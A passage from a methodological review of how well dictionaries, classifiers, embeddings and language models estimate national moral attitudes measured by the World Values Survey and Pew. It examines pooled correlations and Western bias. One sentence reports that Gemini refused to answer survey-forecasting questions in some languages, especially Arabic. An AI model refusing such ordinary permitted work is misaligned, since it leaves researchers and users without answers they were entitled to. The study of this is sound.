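The labels also record salience more than approval. In one of the team's examples of a post about harm, the writer argues that it isn't wrong to punch a Nazi. The label is reasonable because the post is about harming someone, but counting the writer as an opponent of violence would be a mistake. To estimate approval of divorce, annotators would have to mark whether each writer accepts or condemns it. A classifier trained on those labels would come closer to the WVS question than any of the methods above.

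Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy as its agreement with annotators on posts excluded from its training data. This measures how well the classifier labels text, not whether the writers resemble the public, whether they wrote what they believe, or whether people who didn't post would agree with them.

Multilingual classifiers extend the method to more countries. They start from a language model trained on text in many languages, so labelled examples in one language can help classify text in another. Researchers usually check these classifiers against annotators' labels too, ideally with separate annotators for each language. A good score shows that the classifier's output matches those labels in several languages, but not that it matches the attitudes of the people who speak them.

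Even small differences in accuracy between languages can create false differences between countries. Suppose that 22 in every 1,000 posts are moral in both Greece and an English-speaking country, and that a classifier finds 80% of them in each language. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other posts in English and 4% in Greek, it will label about 37 posts per 1,000 as moral in English and 57 in Greek. Greeks would then seem to moralise about 50% more than English speakers, although the true rates are the same.

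Dictionaries have the same problem. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, compared English and Japanese tweets using a moral dictionary in each language, and found relatively more fairness, loyalty and purity in the Japanese ones. The two groups of users may really differ, but the result could also arise because the Japanese dictionary contains more everyday words for those foundations, just as a harsher translation can change the answers to a survey question.

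### Mapping what people associate with a word

*Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) uses word associations instead of running text. In a word-association task, participants see a cue word and reply with the first words that come to mind. Someone who sees "cigarette" might reply "smoke", "cancer" or "gross". Small World of Words, an international project, has collected such replies for more than 12,000 English cues, and there are similar collections in Dutch and in the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay.

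The score for a cue is the share of replies that appear in a moral dictionary, here an updated list of 1,705 words:

MAG(c) = moral replies to c / all replies to c

If people give 300 replies to "cigarette" and 45 of them are on the list, the score is 0.15. The method needs no training and has no settings to adjust, and an analyst can read the replies to see why a word scored as it did. The replies to "cigarette" include health risks and disgust.

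This is a borderline case of a text-derived estimate because the data come from study participants, although nobody asked them for their moral opinions. The method shares the dictionary's main limitation. It measures moral salience rather than approval, because replies of "sin" and "virtue" raise the score equally. The participants are volunteers rather than a national sample. In Dutch and Spanish, the score also depends on how well the moral word list works in translation.

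Word associations can at least pick up recent changes in salience. Ramezani and Xu compared Spanish replies from before the COVID-19 pandemic with replies from December 2020 to April 2022. Among words that had gained moral associations, those related to the pandemic gained more than unrelated words such as "rain". Ramezani (2026) uses other methods to trace how concepts became moral issues over much longer periods.

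### From a person's posts to a person's morals

If moral language reflects moral attitudes, people who care more about purity should write differently from people who care less. Kennedy and colleagues tested this with volunteers on the research website YourMorals.org, who filled in the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six questions on each of the five foundations, and gave the researchers access to their Facebook posts. After filtering, the dataset had 107,798 posts in English by 2,691 people, an average of 40 posts and 1,158 words per person.

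The researchers turned each person's posts into numbers in nine ways, including dictionary counts, embeddings and BERT. For each method, they fitted a statistical model on four-fifths of the participants and used it to predict the questionnaire scores of the rest. They reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

| Foundation | Counts from the original dictionary | Best measure using a moral dictionary | BERT |
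|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Fairness | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Loyalty | 1.3% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Authority | 1.6% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Purity | 2.2% | 10.1% | 20.9% |

Counting words from the original dictionary explained almost none of the variation in people's moral concerns. The newer dictionary did better, as did a hybrid method that uses embeddings to measure how close a person's vocabulary is to the dictionary's. BERT did best throughout. It explained 20.9% of the variation in purity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. That is respectable for a prediction from 40 Facebook posts, but it leaves nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

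Some of the gap between foundations comes from the questionnaire, whose reliability was 0.64 for fairness and 0.87 for purity. Dividing BERT's results by these figures raises them to about 5% for fairness and 24% for purity, so most of the gap remains. The gap may not exist everywhere. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* found that how much Japanese Twitter users valued fairness predicted their use of moral language.

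General measures of language predict scores on nearly every moral foundation better than moral vocabulary does. This helps prediction but raises doubts about validity. People who score high on purity may be more religious, and a model could identify them from posts about church or family without detecting any moral judgement. This works as long as religion and purity are related as they were among the volunteers. In a country where devout people write about other things, or where secular people care a lot about purity, the same model's estimates could be badly wrong.

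Estimates for countries can be good even when predictions for individuals are weak, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of writers. Averaging would not remove any bias that comes from how a whole country uses Facebook.

### How little moral language there is

Americans surveyed by Atari and colleagues estimated that morality came up in about 21.5% of their conversations. The researchers then analysed 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 Americans who carried a device that recorded them at intervals through the day, but human readers found moral content in only 4.7% of the snippets. A classifier found it in only 2.2% of Facebook posts.

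Neither sample was representative. The recordings came from participants in other studies, including breast cancer patients and recently separated adults. The Facebook users appear to come from the same pool of YourMorals.org volunteers as those studied by Kennedy and colleagues. The exact percentages may not hold for other groups, let alone other countries, but both are far below what people guessed.

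The 2.2% of the 111,886 posts that are moral come to about 2,460, fewer than one per person, and they cover every moral subject. If one in a hundred of them concerned divorce, the collection would contain about 25 posts on it, and an estimate of the share that approve could easily be off by 20 percentage points. To find 1,000 posts about divorce, about as many as a national survey has respondents, an analyst would need about 4.5 million posts from that country.

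Large platforms have that many posts for large countries, and Atari and colleagues suggest that public platforms such as Twitter may contain more moral language than private Facebook posts. But collecting more posts cannot recover opinions that people don't express. Atari and colleagues also suspect that people in countries with strict norms rarely voice unpopular values, and may mostly discuss violations of the norms. Posts would then overstate agreement with the norm in some places and how often people break it in others.

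### When embeddings match what people say

Embeddings have done much better in tests of widely shared associations. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 59 things, including jobs, foods, sports, clothes and first names. The respondents used scales from 0 to 100 for gender, class and race, rating, for example, how feminine or masculine a steak is. The researchers compared the average ratings with the same things' positions in four embeddings, trained on news, web pages, Wikipedia and books.

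The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.60 for class, and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race, with the highest for news and the lowest for books. The researchers had converted the text of the books to lower case, which left only four pairs of opposites for the race axis instead of six, and this may partly explain the poor result for books.

The news embedding was also more accurate when the items' ratings differed more. It ordered first names correctly on the race scale in every case where the survey showed a clear difference. For clothes, whose ratings varied little, it was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance.

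Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They asked 247 people on Mechanical Turk about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, mothers and thugs. The questions covered 17 dimensions, including age, gender, race and whether such people tend to be good or bad. They compared these answers, and those from three older surveys, with estimates from 12 embeddings, using several ways of building the axis and measuring positions on it.

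Across all these combinations, the average correlation was only 0.32. Accuracy depended more on the dimension than on the method. It was highest on dimensions where the average ratings differed most from one kind of person to another, and the correlation between accuracy and this spread was 0.91. Good versus bad, the dimension closest to moral approval, was among the more accurate dimensions.

Technical choices could still lower the correlation substantially. For gender, defining the axis with the words from the survey scale instead of "he" and "she" lowered it by about 0.5. The same choice caused no such drop on the other dimensions, so an analyst without survey data would have had little reason to expect one for gender.

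Joseph and Morgan also checked individual beliefs, such as whether people think of boys as younger than judges. With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings got 74.9% of these comparisons right, where guessing would get 50%. They predicted extreme beliefs that nearly everyone shares almost perfectly, but were much less accurate on moderate or disputed ones. Accuracy would probably be lower than 74.9% for a population without a survey, because the researchers needed survey answers to identify the best method.

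This suggests that embeddings should easily separate moral topics on which almost everyone agrees. Greeks rated a man beating his wife 1.5 and sex before marriage 8, and almost any kind of text should reflect a gap that large. It is much less clear that embeddings could separate two countries' views on one disputed topic. German answers on divorce, for example, ranged across the whole scale, with large groups at 5 and at 10. Both studies also covered only Americans and measured stereotypes and connotations, not judgements about conduct.

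### From one country to many

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, compared far more countries. They collected English-language tweets from 2018, sorted them by the location in the user's profile and trained an embedding for each of 99 countries. They used at most 10 million tweets per country, and the smallest set, from Mauritius, had 98,000.

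They measured how far sets of words leaned towards "female" or "male" words. The formula is close to the one above:

bias(W) = average over w in W of **w** · (**f** − **m**) / ‖**f** − **m**‖

Here **f** and **m** are the average coordinates of the female and male words, and W is a set of words, such as those about government. The researchers then compared the results with 18 measures from the World Economic Forum's index of gender gaps, including women's share of seats in parliament.

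The gender gap tended to be smaller in countries where words about government were more closely associated with women. The R² was 0.30 for the overall index, a correlation of about 0.55, and 0.28 for the part that covers political power. Words about community were more closely associated with women in countries with larger economic gaps, with an R² of 0.33. None of four random sets of words had an R² above 0.09, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The R² values may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used a fifth of the countries to choose the best words in each set and then included those countries in the final calculation.

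This is evidence that embeddings can pick up differences between countries, even from tweets in a language many of the users don't speak at home, but it is weaker evidence about attitudes. Where more ministers are women, people will write "she" near "minister" more often, whatever they think of women in politics. The embedding may reflect who holds office, which is also what the index measures. One of the 18 measures, on equal pay for similar work, did come from a survey, and none of the word sets predicted it well.

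Ramezani and Xu compared association scores with answers to the WVS's moral questions from 2005 to 2022, for only four countries. They used English data for the United States, Dutch for the Netherlands, and Spanish for Argentina and Uruguay. Their method matched the survey better than older embeddings and GPT-3.5 in every case, and only GPT-4 performed comparably. Their method did worst in Spanish, possibly because the automatic translation of the moral word list did not account for the regional dialect. The embeddings also did worse in Dutch and Spanish than in English.

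However, their method estimates salience, so they had to change what the survey measures. They rescaled the answers and ignored the sign, so that strong approval and strong disapproval both count as high moral salience and the midpoint counts as none. With the midpoint of the 10-point scale as zero and its ends as −1 and 1, Greece's mean of 7.4 for divorce becomes 0.42. A country with a mean of 3.6 becomes −0.42, which is the same score as Greece's once the sign is dropped.

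The result also probably doesn't measure salience. Someone who says that divorce is always justifiable may mean that it isn't a moral issue, an answer that Pew offers but the WVS does not. Someone who chooses the middle of the scale for abortion may consider it one of the hardest moral questions.

Ramezani and Xu also tested the methods on posts and short texts that annotators had labelled as moral or not, and the methods ranked differently. An embedding method that had done worse than word associations in every comparison with the WVS did better than them on Reddit posts, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.48. It also did better than GPT-4 on all three collections of labelled text. The method that agrees best with annotators could therefore be a worse choice for estimating survey answers.

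Tests of corpus estimates against moral attitudes in many countries appear to be rare. Friedman and colleagues covered 99 countries but mostly compared them on economic and political outcomes. Ramezani and Xu used moral questions, but they calculated correlations across topics within each population, which tests whether a method captures differences between topics, not between countries. A direct test would estimate approval of one practice, such as divorce, from text in each of 50 or more countries and compare the results with the national survey means. It would need enough text about divorce from every country, in the languages people use there, and a classifier that is equally accurate in all of those languages.

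## National moral norms elicited from language models

Estimating attitudes to divorce in 50 countries from a corpus requires enough text about divorce from each country. A language model seems to avoid this requirement because it has already learned from far more text than a research team could collect, and it can produce a number for any country and topic in seconds. But its number for Greece could come from Greek writing about divorce, English writing about Greeks, or published survey results, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone.

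### Turning a model's output into a number

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers who can read these probabilities don't need the model to answer a question at all. Ramezani and Xu wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in their verdict, such as "In Greece getting a divorce is morally good" and the same sentence ending in "morally bad". The score for a pair is

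MS(s⁺, s⁻) = log [ P(w⁺ | c⁺) / P(w⁻ | c⁻) ]

Here s⁺ is the approving sentence and s⁻ the condemning one, w is the last token of each, and c is everything before it. If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.06 and "bad" a probability of 0.03, the score is log 2, or 0.69. A positive score means the approving ending is more likely, and zero means both are equally likely. The final score is the average over five pairs of endings, including "right"/"wrong" and "always justifiable"/"never justifiable", so that it doesn't depend on a single wording.

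The pair closest to the WVS scale is "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Both phrases end in the same word, so the ratio in this formula compares how probable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never". It leaves out whether the model was more likely to write "always" or "never", which is what an analyst wants to know. Comparing the probabilities of the two whole phrases would include this. A log ratio also has no upper or lower limit, so 0.69 does not correspond to any point on the WVS's 1-to-10 scale.

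Many companies don't give outsiders access to their models' token probabilities, so researchers ask the question and record the reply. Because models usually pick tokens partly at random, the reply can change from one attempt to the next. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked a model each survey question ten times and averaged the results. The average is steadier than a single reply, but the ten replies can't be treated as answers from ten people. A model could answer 7 every time about Germany even if Germans disagree with each other.

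Liu and colleagues instead asked for the distribution of answers as a list of percentages. They relied on earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found this method more accurate than reading the probability of each answer option or having the model write out 30 simulated answers in a row. The option probabilities tend to be concentrated on one or two answers, while real populations are more divided.

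A fourth method scores free text. Rystrøm and colleagues told models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down the replies. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then labelled each reply as for, against or neither, and the score was the share in favour among those that took a side. The researchers argue that direct questions produce too much agreement and don't resemble the way people use chatbots. However, any mistakes the labelling model makes become part of the estimate.

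### Whose view the question asks for

Researchers can prompt a model for its own view, have it role-play someone from a country ("Answer as if you are from Greece"), or have it predict what people there would say ("How do you think someone from Greece would answer?"). Vicario and colleagues used the survey's own wording, which elicits the model's view, and they explicitly do not treat the replies as stand-ins for public opinion. Researchers can check predictions quite directly against a survey. Role-play is harder to judge because a real Greek could give any answer on the scale.

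Some prompts don't fit neatly into these categories. "In Greece getting a divorce is morally good" could have been written by a Greek, a tourist or a sociologist. Ramezani and Xu also tried "People in Greece believe getting a divorce is morally good", which is closer to what the WVS measures, but it gave substantially worse results. In the prompt that named no country, Liu and colleagues told models to rely on their "understanding of how humans may respond", so the prompt called for a forecast about people in general rather than the model's own opinion.

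### GPT-3 and the norms of 55 countries

In an early study, Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Isabelle Augenstein (2022) turned cross-national survey questions into prompts for multilingual models in 13 languages. They averaged the survey answers over broad categories such as ethical values and found that the models' scores did not correlate with those averages in the countries where the languages are spoken.

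Ramezani and Xu looked at individual topics instead and chose models trained mainly on English. They tested Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that assigns coordinates to whole sentences, along with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and its much larger GPT-3. Only about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. The comparison covered 19 topics in 55 countries from wave 7 of the WVS and eight topics from Pew's 2013 survey. All correlations are pooled over countries and topics.

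| Survey | GPT-2 Large, probabilities | GPT-3, probabilities | GPT-3, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pew | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The better way of questioning GPT-3 depended on the survey. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's survey website, so that page was in its training data, but the ratings it generated did not match the published ones.

GPT-3 did far better on a different test, in which the prompts named no country. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 statements about right and wrong. GPT-3 probably captured English speakers' morals better than other people's, which would explain part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.41, but the WVS test was also harder. The 100 statements included ones that almost everyone agrees on, such as that you should not kill people, while the WVS list includes divorce and abortion. The WVS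 test also required the model to get differences between countries right. For both reasons, GPT-3 would probably have scored lower on the WVS test even if it had captured every country's morals equally well.

Splitting the WVS results by country gives better evidence of a Western lean. The correlations were higher for rich Western countries than for the rest, and higher for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. This held when the researchers drew the same number of countries from each group. European and North American survey means correlate at 0.94, so a model that has learned American opinion also matches much of European opinion.

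For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 rated abortion, casual sex, political violence and a man beating his wife as more acceptable, relative to its other scores, than people there do. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there do. Ramezani and Xu suggest that the errors on violence may arise because English texts often mention political violence in connection with non-English-speaking countries, and a model may treat this association as approval. Embeddings have a similar weakness when they place "divorce" near "bitter" and "custody".

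The researchers also tested whether the models could identify the topics on which countries disagree most. For each topic, they calculated how widely the country scores varied in the survey and in the model, then correlated the two. On the WVS, GPT-2 Medium reached a correlation of 0.73. GPT-3 showed no significant correlation, and its scores varied more across countries for stealing than for abortion. GPT-3 therefore had the best pooled correlation but was worse than a far smaller model at identifying disagreement. A model can reach a respectable pooled correlation by reflecting the fact that people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce.

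Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2 further on WVS data, written as sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". Its correlation with the WVS rose from 0.27 to 0.83 for country-topic pairs left out of the training data and from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries left out entirely, but only from 0.29 to 0.51 for topics left out entirely. A model that had learned only each topic's worldwide average would also do well on new countries, so that result is limited evidence that GPT-2 learned how countries differ. The extra training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with English speakers' norms from 0.80 to about 0.71.

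### From 0.41 to 0.90

A group at Utrecht University used the same two surveys in three papers. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested five small models, including two sizes of GPT-2. They concluded that the models rate most conduct as too acceptable and make countries look too similar. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average WVS score was −0.58, while the models' averages ran from 0.10 to 0.47. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and at most 0.021 in the models. But the models' scores are log ratios, which don't share the survey's scale, so these comparisons prove little. A simpler and more convincing test had the models judge whether two countries hold similar views on a topic. Their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

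Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. Larger models did not always match the WVS better. The correlation was −0.33 for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and 0.44 for Gemma with 9 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.50. The researchers could not read the probabilities of OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a rating from −1 to 1. GPT-4o's advantage over most of the other models may partly reflect this difference in method.

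The third paper, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), used both methods on 20 models. To get ratings, it had each model recall the main social norms for each country and topic, reason step by step and then give a score. It averaged the scores from five runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90 with the WVS, and GPT-4o reached 0.89. For every model, ratings given after reasoning correlated better with the surveys than probabilities did, by an average of 0.10 on the WVS and 0.17 on Pew. The rise from GPT-3's 0.41 therefore reflects better questioning as well as better models.

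The estimates have two weaknesses despite the 0.90 correlation. The average correlation across models was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, a pattern much like the one Ramezani and Xu found. Estimates can also be inaccurate even when the correlation is high. Even the best group of models missed by an average of 0.22 on divorce and 0.41 on political violence, on a two-unit scale. These errors are equivalent to about 1 point for divorce and 1.8 points for political violence on the WVS scale. A one-point error is more than a third of the gap between Germany and Malaysia on divorce.

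The Utrecht papers also report very different correlations for the same models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between sentence probabilities and the WVS is 0.04 in *Exploring Cultural Variations* and 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL*. For GPT-4o's ratings, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.89, respectively. Asking the model to reason first could explain the gap for GPT-4o, but not for Llama, because both papers used Llama's probabilities and very similar sentences. Until someone explains the difference, any single model's score is best treated as a rough estimate.

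The group's treatment of missing answers is a further problem. In the two papers on older models, the researchers replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging on a scale of 1 to 10, so a person who declined to answer counted as more disapproving than one who said "never justifiable". If 10% of a country's respondents decline and the rest average 5, the mean becomes 4.5. In *EvalMORAAL*, the researchers substituted 0 after rescaling the answers, so it stands for the middle of the scale. That paper also has scores for the 17 country-topic pairs missing from Ramezani and Xu's data, so it probably counts a country as neutral on questions that its survey team never asked.

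In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues had the models judge whether one another's explanations were coherent. Models whose explanations received more approval also tended to match the WVS better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 20 models. For Pew, the correlation was 0.39, which could be chance. Peer approval might help an analyst without survey data choose a model, but it wouldn't identify the countries that the model gets wrong.

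### One forecast for 66 countries

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of eight models with 66 countries and territories, GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.86. The prompt named no country, and GPT-5 forecast a single distribution for each question. The score measures how close that distribution came to the 66 publics on average. A model could get this score without any information about how countries differ, so it is not strong evidence that GPT-5 can predict what different publics think.

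The single forecast matched some countries better than others. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but only 0.79 for Egypt and for Myanmar. China was not among its closest matches, so the developer's home country seems to matter less than one might expect.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the average of all the countries' distributions as the forecast for each country. This average was closer to most countries' distributions than the forecasts from the models, which were not told which country was meant. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, did not beat the average for any country. An elicited estimate should beat it before anyone credits the model with knowledge of a particular country.

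The same study compared the models with older surveys, using 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7. The models came closest to wave 7. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold contemporary views and because recent opinion is better represented online. They may be right, but the choice of countries may also have favoured wave 7. The comparison included only countries where a model's wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the world average's score. Because the models did worse than the world average in most countries, these were mostly countries that a model fitted comparatively well in that wave. For GPT-5 they were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. A model will tend to fit countries selected this way less well in other waves, even if it doesn't lean towards recent opinion.

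### Role-play and forecasts compared

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude how someone from a given country would answer questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys. Naming a country could change the answers, but it could also lead the model to justify them with stereotypes. Later studies often asked models to role-play instead, so it was hard to tell whether their results differed because of the models or the prompts.

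Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put the same 101 WVS questions to four models in several ways, covering 13 countries and seven languages. In one version, the researchers only translated the question. In the others, they also told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as if it came from there, or asked it how someone from there would answer.

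They measured how much closer each version came to the survey than the model's plain English answer:

improvement = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the plain English answer, R is the answer under the new prompt, H is the distribution of human answers, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. For questions with ordered options, d is the same normalised Wasserstein distance that the alignment score uses. A negative result means the prompt made the match worse.

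| Model | Translation only | User from the country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the models and made no difference for Claude. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat role-play in all 13 countries. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable forecasts for only 79% of questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. This was mostly because Gemini refused to answer in some languages, especially Arabic. Every prompt ended by telling the model to pick the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. That instruction is confusing in a question about someone else's view, and the forecasts might have been even better with a different ending.

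These distances can't fall to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with the answers of a whole public. If 60% of a country says yes to a question and 40% says no, the best single answer is yes, and its distance is 0.4. GPT-5.4's average distance after forecasting was 0.27, and much of that may be unavoidable. Subtracting 0.27 from 1 doesn't give a figure comparable to GPT-5's score of 0.86, because GPT-5 could spread its answer over all the options.

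The gains were largest for countries that differ most from the English-speaking world. Forecasts for Jordan improved most for three of the four models, while GPT-5.4's forecast for Great Britain improved by only 0.010. This is partly because a model whose plain answers already resemble British ones has little room to improve. But that doesn't explain why Qwen's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its plain answers. Models seem to predict the large, well-known contrasts between countries better than the small ones.

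GPT-5.4 improved by 0.187 on religion and science but by only 0.076 on questions of morality and worldview. It failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents express in institutions, and it predicted more trust among Indians than they report. A model may therefore do well on a broad set of WVS questions mainly because it can predict which countries are religious. A national score also doesn't show whether the model predicts some groups within the country better than others.

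### Whether the language of the prompt can stand in for culture

If people's values shape what they write, a model might answer more like a German when questioned in German. Developers would find this convenient, because they can always tell what language a user is writing in but often don't know the user's country. Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found no such effect for Claude.

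Liu and colleagues did find one. They tested ten countries where the WVS had used a single language, and matching it improved the alignment score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The gains were modest. When the prompt named no country, the average over the eight models rose by between 0.001 for Uruguay and 0.028 for Vietnam. On a 10-point question, 0.028 is a quarter of a point. GPT-5's scores allow a comparison with role-play:

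| Country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, role-play | Local language, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Vietnam | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Brazil | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| Chile | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.913 |

Prompting GPT-5 in the local language noticeably improved its match with opinion in Vietnam and Japan. For China and Germany, naming the country in an English prompt helped more than translating the prompt, and doing both added almost nothing further. In Brazil, the local language made the match worse. The three Spanish-speaking countries gained little on average across the models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may bring out an average of many countries' opinions. A better match with Germany would be stronger evidence if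 answers in German moved more towards German opinion than towards, say, Japanese opinion.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that translation alone made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. They compared single answers with the responses of everyone interviewed in a language, while Liu and colleagues compared distributions with one country's responses. The two results therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but the effect can't be large if its sign changes with the method.

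Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, so text in those languages should reflect a fairly distinct set of values. They tested three Gemma models from Google and three models from OpenAI. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American opinion than to local opinion, and in Danish three were. None were in Portuguese, where the models were compared with opinion in Portugal and Brazil.

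Models that were better at a language also did not reliably match its speakers' opinions better. Among the Gemma models, those with higher scores on language tests matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch those with higher scores matched worse. The best match in the study was a correlation of only about 0.4, partly because the models' answers varied so much with the wording of the prompt. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give more consistent answers.

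Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting. Jais, an Arabic model, became slightly worse on average for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when asked to forecast, while all four large models improved. But Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is better evidence about small models than about Arabic ones.

To study the whole pattern of differences between countries, Vicario and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the justifiability questions from the WVS and EVS in the languages that each country's interviewers had used. Where a country used several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. The model's answers varied by language, but not in the way that survey answers vary by country. The gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world was smaller than in the surveys,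 while differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

Results varied greatly by subject. The model judged tax cheating and bribery more harshly than most publics did, and almost equally harshly in every language. Its scores on abortion, divorce and homosexuality stayed near the range typical of rich Western countries. Its scores on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers do. The method also necessarily gives the same score to any two countries surveyed only in Spanish, whatever their people think. The study covers one small model, and the scores are that model's own judgments rather than predictions of people's views.

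Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, used stories instead of survey questions. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into all 14 languages, and asked three people per language what the moral of the story was. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and several smaller models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were close to the human ones, and human judges preferred them, but they varied markedly less from language to language and drew on a narrower set of values.

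The human answers make this finding harder to interpret. Morals from people who spoke different languages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, a difference that could be due to chance. So there was little variation between language groups for the models to reproduce. Most of the variation they failed to reproduce was among individuals, including those from the same country. The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's. This would make people seem somewhat more different from models than they are, although the researchers repeated their tests with those answers included where they could.

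## What an agreement score shows and what can inflate it

An estimate can agree closely with a survey overall and still get every comparison between countries wrong. Suppose that a survey and a text-derived estimate score three countries from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable):

| Country | Stealing, survey | Stealing, estimate | Divorce, survey | Divorce, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
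| A | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the survey, country A is the strictest on both topics, but the text-based estimates rank it the most lenient on both. The within-item correlation is −1 for both stealing and divorce, the worst possible result, but the pooled correlation over all six pairs is 0.90.

This happens because both sources put stealing near −0.8 and divorce near 0.3, and that gap is much wider than the differences between countries. The numerator of the pooled correlation has two parts:

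Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = n Σ_q (x̄_q − x̄)(ȳ_q − ȳ) + Σ_q Σ_c (x_cq − x̄_q)(y_cq − ȳ_q)

Here n is the number of countries, x_cq is the survey score of country c on question q, and x̄_q is the average for that question. In the example, differences between questions contribute 1.815 and differences between countries contribute −0.10. Dividing the total of 1.715 by 1.915 gives 0.90.

A forecast that ignored differences between countries and gave every country the average for each question would do even better. Its pooled correlation would be √B, where B is the share of the survey's total variation that lies between questions. Here B is 0.95, so the correlation is 0.97.

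### Published correlations that mix topics

Some of the most prominent results for language models are pooled correlations. Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.41 for GPT-3 across 1,028 country-topic pairs, and Mohammadi and colleagues' *EvalMORAAL* reports 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus across 1,045 pairs. Correlations across topics within a single country have the same weakness.

Still, topics alone probably don't explain the 0.90. In an earlier paper from the same Utrecht group, the variance between countries' scores on a topic averages about 0.075. A forecast without any country information could then reach 0.90 only if the topics' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.57, or 2.5 points on the WVS scale. Since the average over all topics is only about 2.9, many topics would need worldwide averages very close to 1 and a few would need averages far above the middle of the scale, which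 seems unlikely. Claude 3 Opus probably did capture some differences between countries, but the pooled score doesn't show how many.

In *EvalMORAAL*, the three best models missed by about 0.28 on average across the 19 WVS topics. A forecast that gave every country the world average for each topic would miss by at most 0.27 on average, because an average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation. This comparison is rough, since the variance and the errors come from papers that handled missing answers differently. The forecaster would also need the survey to know the world averages. But the comparison suggests that a model can correlate at 0.90 with a survey and be no closer to the actual figures than this forecast.

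### GPT-4 and the single moral dimension

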